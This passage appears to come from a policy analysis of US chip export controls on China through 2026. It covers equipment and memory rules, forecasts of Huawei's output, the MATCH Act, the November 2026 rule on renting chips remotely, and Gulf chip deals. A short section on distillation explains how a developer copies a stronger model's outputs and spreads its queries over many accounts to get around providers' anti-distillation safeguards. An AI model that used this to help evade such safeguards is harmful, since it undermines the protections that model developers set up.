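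In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reach of its export controls. Its slides for exporters, *Advanced Computing SME Rule*, list 24 newly controlled types of tool and two new foreign direct product rules. One rule covers equipment bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and the other covers a wider range of goods for 16 named organisations linked to advanced chip factories.

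### The Applied Materials case

American toolmakers have also exported restricted equipment to China. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for selling ion implanters to SMIC without the necessary licences. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Freifeld and Ward (2026) report in *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* that the company sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. It still needed a licence because US law covers re-exports.

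Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's note, counts 56 shipments worth about $126 million. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, and the second-highest in BIS's history. The shipments took place between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*, so the penalty came more than three years after the last of them, and a fine does not remove machines from SMIC's factories. The fine is also small compared with lawful and disputed trade. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

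### The December 2024 memory control

The December 2024 rule also restricted HBM for the first time. Its limit on bandwidth per square millimetre is so low that a stack of HBM2E, already an old generation by then, reaches roughly twice the permitted figure. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the foreign direct product rule can extend the restriction to stacks made outside the United States. This reach was essential because two South Korean firms make most of the world's supply.

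The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave buyers time to prepare by letting exporters wait until 31 December to comply with most of the rule, which took effect on 2 December (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, 2024). Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in that month, and that China's total stock of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

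Memory then became the limiting part for Chinese AI chips, mainly because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is difficult to make. Manufacturers must etch thousands of tiny vertical channels through each memory die, fill them with metal, thin the dies and stack eight or more of them without a fault. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, had plenty of capacity for ordinary memory in 2025 but had shipped little HBM. Patel and colleagues noticed that Chinese negotiators asked the US government to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that the Chinese government also saw memory as the tightest constraint.

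### The TSMC dies and the foundry rule

Huawei could rely on stockpiled memory partly because it had also stockpiled processors. US rules had restricted its access to TSMC since 2020, but by Patel and colleagues' count it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

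A contract chipmaker (a foundry) knows which company placed an order but may not know who will use the dies or what a finished package can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore shifted the burden of proof to the exporter. According to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, BIS now presumes that any advanced logic chip that a foundry or packaging company exports is a restricted data centre chip. The exporter can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance limits. Otherwise, a foundry packaging the chip outside China, or an approved packaging company, can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone processors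 usually have fewer than that, while an H100 has 80 billion.

The transistor count appeals to regulators because a packager can check it without trusting the customer. But in November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers it has neither approved nor authorised, so the designer's identity now matters more. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the options affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline in April.

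It is unclear how well the rule works. Eight months after it took effect, Patel and colleagues believed Huawei was still getting data centre processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies. Chinese phone makers can also lawfully use TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity free for AI chips.

### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of what Huawei can produce under these controls. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, works out how many chips that memory supports, and converts them to H100e. For 2026, the result is about 1.5 million chips:

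| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's own expectations, although Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million. Huawei therefore makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

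Huawei's position is more fragile than the total suggests. A 950 is equivalent to only about half an H100e, so the older 910C must account for nearly two fifths of the 880,000. The 910C uses foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The 950PR uses memory that China can make in quantity, but the chip's memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating text.

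To see what China could sustain alone, Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output with Chinese HBM only. It split Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable memory each company gets and the amount of computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

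Huawei would make around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 2028 gap with Nvidia would be 32-fold rather than 100-fold.

The HBM control has the larger effect now, but that effect shrinks as CXMT expands. The lithography controls then matter more because they keep each Huawei chip weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times as large as Huawei's.

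### Forecasts of faster progress

SemiAnalysis rates China's factories more highly. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and Huawei is building its own factories. At the 35% yield calculated above, a wafer holds about 62 working dies the size of the 950's. Making 1.5 million two-die chips a year would take about 4,000 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

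At about 0.8 H100e each, those chips would total about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate but only about a sixth of Nvidia's output. The two forecasts therefore differ less than they appear to. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. It also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips without more foreign memory. If Epoch AI's count is right, Huawei has exceeded that prediction, mostly by designing the 950PR around a kind of memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

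For later years, much depends on how quickly CXMT converts its ordinary memory lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis thought China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. Twenty million stacks would equip about 5 million 950DT chips, which use four stacks each. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. But it treats them as year-end rates rather than annual averages, and it allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Those two choices alone cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

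Yields could also be higher or lower than assumed. SemiAnalysis calls its yield assumptions conservative and thinks SMIC may well exceed them. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the bottleneck through 2028, so its figures for domestic output are too high if processors or packaging run short first.

Packaging is the hardest assumption to judge. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, yet SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. From 2030, Huawei also intends to stack processor dies in its AI chips, a method it calls LogicFolding. Chinese companies are good at packaging, and many of the machines that bond dies together fall outside the export controls. But both dies in a stack have to work. At the defect density used above, about half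 the stacks of two phone chips would work, compared with less than 2% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, is meant to close the gaps between American and allied rules. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their machines. The controls would cover any foreign machine that contains American parts or chips made with American technology. ASML would find them hard to avoid because it makes light sources in San Diego.

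As introduced, the bill covers every immersion DUV machine, along with the tools that etch and fill the vertical channels in HBM. Those tools illustrate the current mismatch, since controls apply to etching tools from the American company Lam Research but not to those from Tokyo Electron, according to Epoch AI. The bill also covers servicing, including repairs, software updates and remote troubleshooting, at plants belonging to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and others. This could affect machines that China already owns, which a ban on new sales cannot do. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

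The Dutch foreign ministry told reporters that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%.

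ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese companies build their own machines sooner. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for DUV, which is much easier to copy than EUV. It is a weaker argument for continuing sales, because China already funds domestic toolmakers while buying from ASML. Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

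The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 contains a softer version of the original bill. Shepardson and Freifeld quote Chris McGuire, who thinks it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. A long deadline for allies could let Chinese buyers stock up before the controls begin. Samsung needed only a month's notice to ship 7 million stacks of HBM, and the original bill would give Chinese factories five months to order machines.

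## Restrictions on renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips can rent them in a Malaysian or American data centre, send them code and data over the internet, and download the results. The chips never enter China, so the licence requirements for shipments to China do not apply. Rented chips are the *R* in the earlier account of national compute. The United States left such rentals largely unrestricted until 19 November 2026.

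### Why renting was lawful

The EAR, the main US export rules, apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands, but a cloud customer receives only the output of a calculation. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when foreigners ran a program on an American server, provided they could not download the program or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

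Keeping most controlled goods out of a country also keeps out their benefits, but the output of chips can easily be sent across borders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A developer can therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and run it in China the next day.

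### American clouds, leased clusters and small providers

Some Chinese companies rented chips from American firms. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to a report in The Information that Data Center Dynamics summarised. China Telecom sought a similar arrangement, and Alibaba and Tencent reportedly discussed setting up their own American data centres with Nvidia. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* (Osawa and Holmes, 2024) reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, Nvidia servers outside China.

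The largest known deals are leases of whole clusters in Southeast Asia. A local company buys and runs the chips, and a Chinese company rents most or all of them. In 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware describes the cluster as 500 racks worth around $2.5 billion, which Aolani would own and operate. That is about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had at the time, which it told the *Journal* was about $100 million, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

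A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the Aolani cluster would amount to roughly 90,000 H100e. Under the assumptions used earlier for xAI's Grok 4, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 160 days. ByteDance also uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats that cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad.

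Least is known about "neoclouds", small cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing these firms for access but could not tell how many firms had agreed. Intermediaries make the trade harder to trace. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes how Alibaba uses chips in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under US investigation. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns.

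Another Tom's Hardware article, on Chinese plans to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips, lists the drawbacks of renting as small allocations, queues, delays over long distances and little freedom to customise the system. The developer's distance from the chips seems to matter little in a large training run, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk therefore seems mistaken in arguing that delays probably rule out such runs. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the ChinaTalk article replied.

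### Customer identification and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must. This "know your customer" rule would have given the government information without banning rentals to Chinese companies. It had not come into force by April 2026. A rule for American cloud companies would also not have covered a firm such as Aolani, which buys its own chips and rents them out.

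BIS's legal powers rest on the movement of goods. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency clear authority over remote use. By August 2026, the House had passed the bill with bipartisan support, but the Senate had not.

Pressure to restrict rentals grew after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored almost as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips, although renting was still legal. The Commerce Department had by then shelved its draft rules on chip rentals.

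### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that finally restricted rentals, as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) acknowledges. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

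The rule leaves most of the 2009 opinion in place. It stays within BIS's established powers over goods by controlling the supply of chips to data centres and making the licence requirement depend on who will use the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

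Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a cloud firm that has $100 million worth of hardware places an order for $2.5 billion worth of servers. A server maker that did not ask who would rent them would have trouble claiming ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

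A company that signs a contract counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. Alibaba's Singaporean shell therefore counts as Chinese, despite the Cayman Islands company in between. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent would be harder to classify.

The control also covers changes of use after a sale. Suppose a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s for a Japanese customer, who later left. The operator would need a licence to rent them to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The control applies to chips already in Thailand because the EAR treat a change of user or use within a foreign country as a transfer. Building the chips into a foreign-made system does not avoid the control, because the usual EAR exemption for foreign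 goods with only a small share of American content does not apply.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year, but much weaker for one content to keep renting out the chips it has. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier Chinese rentals contestable. BIS itself had said for years that providing computing power was outside its rules.

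The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, because BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. This exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such a system. It also makes the rule harder to police, because chips that recommend videos can be switched to training a language model the same day. The control also appears not to affect chips that stay in the United States, such as those ByteDance rented from Oracle there, because BIS describes it as covering shipments to overseas data centres.

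Other parts of the rule require licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, regardless of who rents them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is American.

### The threshold as a number of chips

To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. For the H100:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
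| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 39,600 | about 300 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 215 |

These estimates use ChinaTalk's comparison, which puts the B200's total processing performance (TPP) at 2.5 times the H100's. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so the limit equals just over four racks of B200s or about three racks of B300s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be about 119 times the limit.

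BIS says the control is meant to stop companies from training advanced models, but the threshold is much lower than that aim requires. On 758 H100s, the Grok 4 training run would take about 52 years. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. The control also applies to inference, so an operator that serves a popular Chinese chatbot from Malaysia can need a licence even if nobody trains anything there. The low threshold does help enforcement by making it harder to hide a large cluster behind a series of small contracts at the same site.

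### Splitting customers across sites

The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one.

An operator might have five Chinese customers, each renting 200 H100s at the same site. If BIS adds the customers together, as the law firm's description suggests, the site provides them with about 15.8 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. The operator could move two of the customers to another site. The first site would then provide 9.5 million TPP and the second 6.3 million, both below the threshold. But if the operator connects the sites so that either can take over the other's work, they count as one site.

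Splitting chips among unlinked sites would not work for a large training run. ByteDance would have to spread its 36,000 B200s over about 119 sites, and the chips could not exchange data quickly enough to train one model together. Inference is much easier to split because each user's question can go to a different site. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and serve its users from all of them. It is unclear whether the sites would count as linked if the company itself balanced the traffic between them.

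Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating Chinese customers from everyone else. This seems to be because the licence requirement applies to chips going into a data centre that serves Chinese customers above the threshold, even if the chips are meant for other customers. Serving Chinese customers from a separate, unlinked building would protect the supply of chips to the rest of the business, but chips for that building would still need a licence.

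### Whether to leave rental open

Nvidia makes the commercial case for allowing rental. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, the company said that the rules permitted clouds outside controlled countries "by design" and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. It also argued that export controls had already given the Chinese market to foreign competitors and that America must not lose the rest of Asia. Nvidia profits from these sales, but its argument has some merit, because Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Huawei chips or adapt their software to them.

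Renting out chips also leaves more control with friendly operators than selling them does. An operator can see who its customer is and how many chips the customer uses, and it can end the service, which the 90-day deadline relies on. The US government has no comparable way to switch off an H200 after it is sold to a company in Shanghai, yet the government opened a route for such sales in January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals.

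In practice, the government has had little of this visibility. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. For this reason, the ChinaTalk article supports customer identification even if the government blocks no one. Foreign operators that serve Chinese customers through intermediaries are even harder to monitor.

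Being able to cut off a customer is also of limited use against training, because a developer keeps any finished model it has already downloaded. Ending the contract does stop the developer from training its next model on the same chips, and it immediately reduces the inference the developer can run abroad. The case for rental is therefore stronger for inference than for training, although the November rule treats the two alike.

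The main argument against rental is the strength of the chips on offer. If a Chinese company can rent tens of thousands of the Blackwell chips that it may not import, the limits on exports to China add some expense and inconvenience but do not keep it from the best hardware. A government that wants those limits to slow Chinese training has to restrict large rentals too. The threshold need not be as low as 758 H100s, and a higher one combined with customer identification would have preserved more of the benefits of rental.

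Congress may yet put the control on firmer legal ground through the remote access provisions of the defence bill.

### The expected effect on Moonshot

Moonshot is the clearest example of how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. It usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July, before the rule, Moonshot was already seeking more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3.

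Moving from a release every six months to one every year raises the average age of a developer's newest model from three months to six. If each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before, this change would put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, and up to six months further behind just before a release. The real effect could be larger, because a developer with less computing power may also have to train smaller models. It could also be smaller, because the report describes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule permits small rentals and allows operators to apply for licences.

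The rule's early effect on rental prices appears modest. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, and some of that fall may have come before the rule. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres are trying to sell their capacity to American customers. If they succeed, the rule will move computing power from Chinese developers to American ones without changing the total.

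### Distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without renting any, through distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In the simplest version, training reduces this quantity for each answer:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

- *x* is the prompt.
- *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the stronger model's answer.
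- *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to that token, having seen the prompt and the earlier tokens.

*L* falls as the weaker model becomes more likely to produce the text that the stronger one produced. The stronger model's developer may have used enormous amounts of computing power to find good ways of solving problems by trial and error. The copier can skip much of that search because it has worked examples to train on.

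A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Training on those answers would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could do this in a little over an hour. A cluster at the rental threshold is therefore more than large enough for this stage, and the chips that produce the answers may never leave the United States.

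The copier still needs a capable model to start from, which takes far more computing power to train, and chips to run the result.

The main measures against distillation in 2026 have come from the companies whose models others copy, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have strengthened their safeguards. A company can close suspicious accounts, limit the number of queries or hide a model's reasoning. Each of these can inconvenience honest customers, and a copier can spread its queries over many accounts. In July, American accusations against Moonshot included the claim that it had extracted capabilities from US models to build Kimi K3, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*.

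The safeguards may already be slowing Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new limits on overseas computing could delay the model until early 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match models with two to three trillion parameters.

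## Deciding which other countries get chips

A company in Dubai or Jakarta can resell its chips to a Chinese buyer or rent them to one, so to enforce export controls on China, US officials also have to decide how far to trust other countries and how many chips to let each have. The October 2023 rule did this crudely, by requiring licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a worldwide formula. The Trump administration dropped the formula and has since dealt with countries a few at a time.

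### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It addressed the risk that a rival might steal or misuse frontier models trained on large clusters outside China. Earlier controls were based on the military risk posed by even a few chips in China.

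The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on this list. Others, such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group with India, Israel, Brazil and the Gulf states. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing restrictions.

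Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The cap was measured in TPP, so fewer of the newer chips would have fit under it, about 20,000 in the case of B200s. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications up to the cap and denial above it. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have had its cap doubled. Separately, each buyer could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

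The cap was the same for every country, regardless of population. It allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. It was fairly generous for training. Under the assumptions used earlier, a country that put all 49,900 H100s in one cluster could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 290 days. BIS wanted these countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier.

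### Company authorisations

Large data centre companies could apply for a company authorisation, which came with strict requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips that went to authorised companies did not count against a country's cap.

A company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could use one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. It could place at most 25% of its computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's national cap. Three such companies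 could have put 210,000 there.

Companies from the middle group needed a separate authorisation for each country. Their limit started at 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts the final figure at up to 320,000 advanced GPUs. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need.

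The caps would therefore have limited the total number of chips in a country much less than they appeared to. They would mainly have affected who owned the chips, because they favoured American cloud companies over local firms without an authorisation.

### Withdrawal of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) describes the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and foreign governments.

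BIS promised a replacement but did not publish one for 18 months. Meanwhile, it left the old rule in its regulations but did not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster says companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of the old rule. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it still has jurisdiction over them in any country, even where no licence is currently needed.

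### The Gulf deals

The 2023 licence requirements still applied to the Gulf states after the Diffusion Rule was dropped, which gave the Trump administration something to bargain with. President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia during a visit to the region in May 2025.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main local buyer | G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | Humain, a state-backed AI company |
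| Chips under discussion in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand over five years |
| Chips authorised for the local buyer in November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | The same |
| Investment pledged in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |

The 500,000 figure comes from a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it builds at home. Its domestic plans centre on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. The investment pledges are large compared with either country's economy, and they cover much more than AI.

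The first authorisations were far smaller than the headline figures. If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them have a total TPP of about 1.96 billion. That is about two and a half times the UAE's standard cap under the Diffusion Rule, but only 24% more than the rule would have allowed G42 as an authorised company at the end of 2025. The larger promises go well beyond the rule's limits. If G42 received 100,000 B300s a year, one year's supply would exceed its entire allowance for 2027.

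The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. G42 had long been preparing for such conditions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. G42 later set up a compliance framework called the Regulated Technology Environment, which covers physical security, chip access and customer screening. These safeguards address theft and misuse, but they rely on continued cooperation from G42 and the UAE government because the chips are on Emirati soil.

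Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to military attack. Soon after the United States and Israel began the war on Iran on 28 February 2026, drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A 5-gigawatt campus within range of Iranian drones puts a lot of computing power at risk in one place. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have capped each American company's exposure there, although BIS wrote it for other reasons. The published terms of the Gulf deals contain no such limit.

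### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. Groups of companies propose a package of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. If officials select the proposal, the companies get diplomatic support and priority access to federal loans and guarantees, but they must still comply with export controls.

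A buyer that takes the whole package depends on American suppliers for much more than chips, and would find it expensive to switch. The Biden administration wanted something similar. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the Diffusion Rule, called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The two administrations disagreed mainly on method. Biden's officials used published quotas, while Trump's have used subsidised offers and negotiated approvals.

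### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule brought back formal distinctions between countries, though for far fewer of them. It restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these five have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

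Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. The Diffusion Rule would have given American cloud companies a similar advantage, but with a 7% limit. Local companies may also be worse off than under the old rule's small-order exception, because Morrison Foerster lists only one 2025 licence exception as surviving, and it covers chip manufacturing.

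The table compares the licence rules for a local company buying advanced chips.

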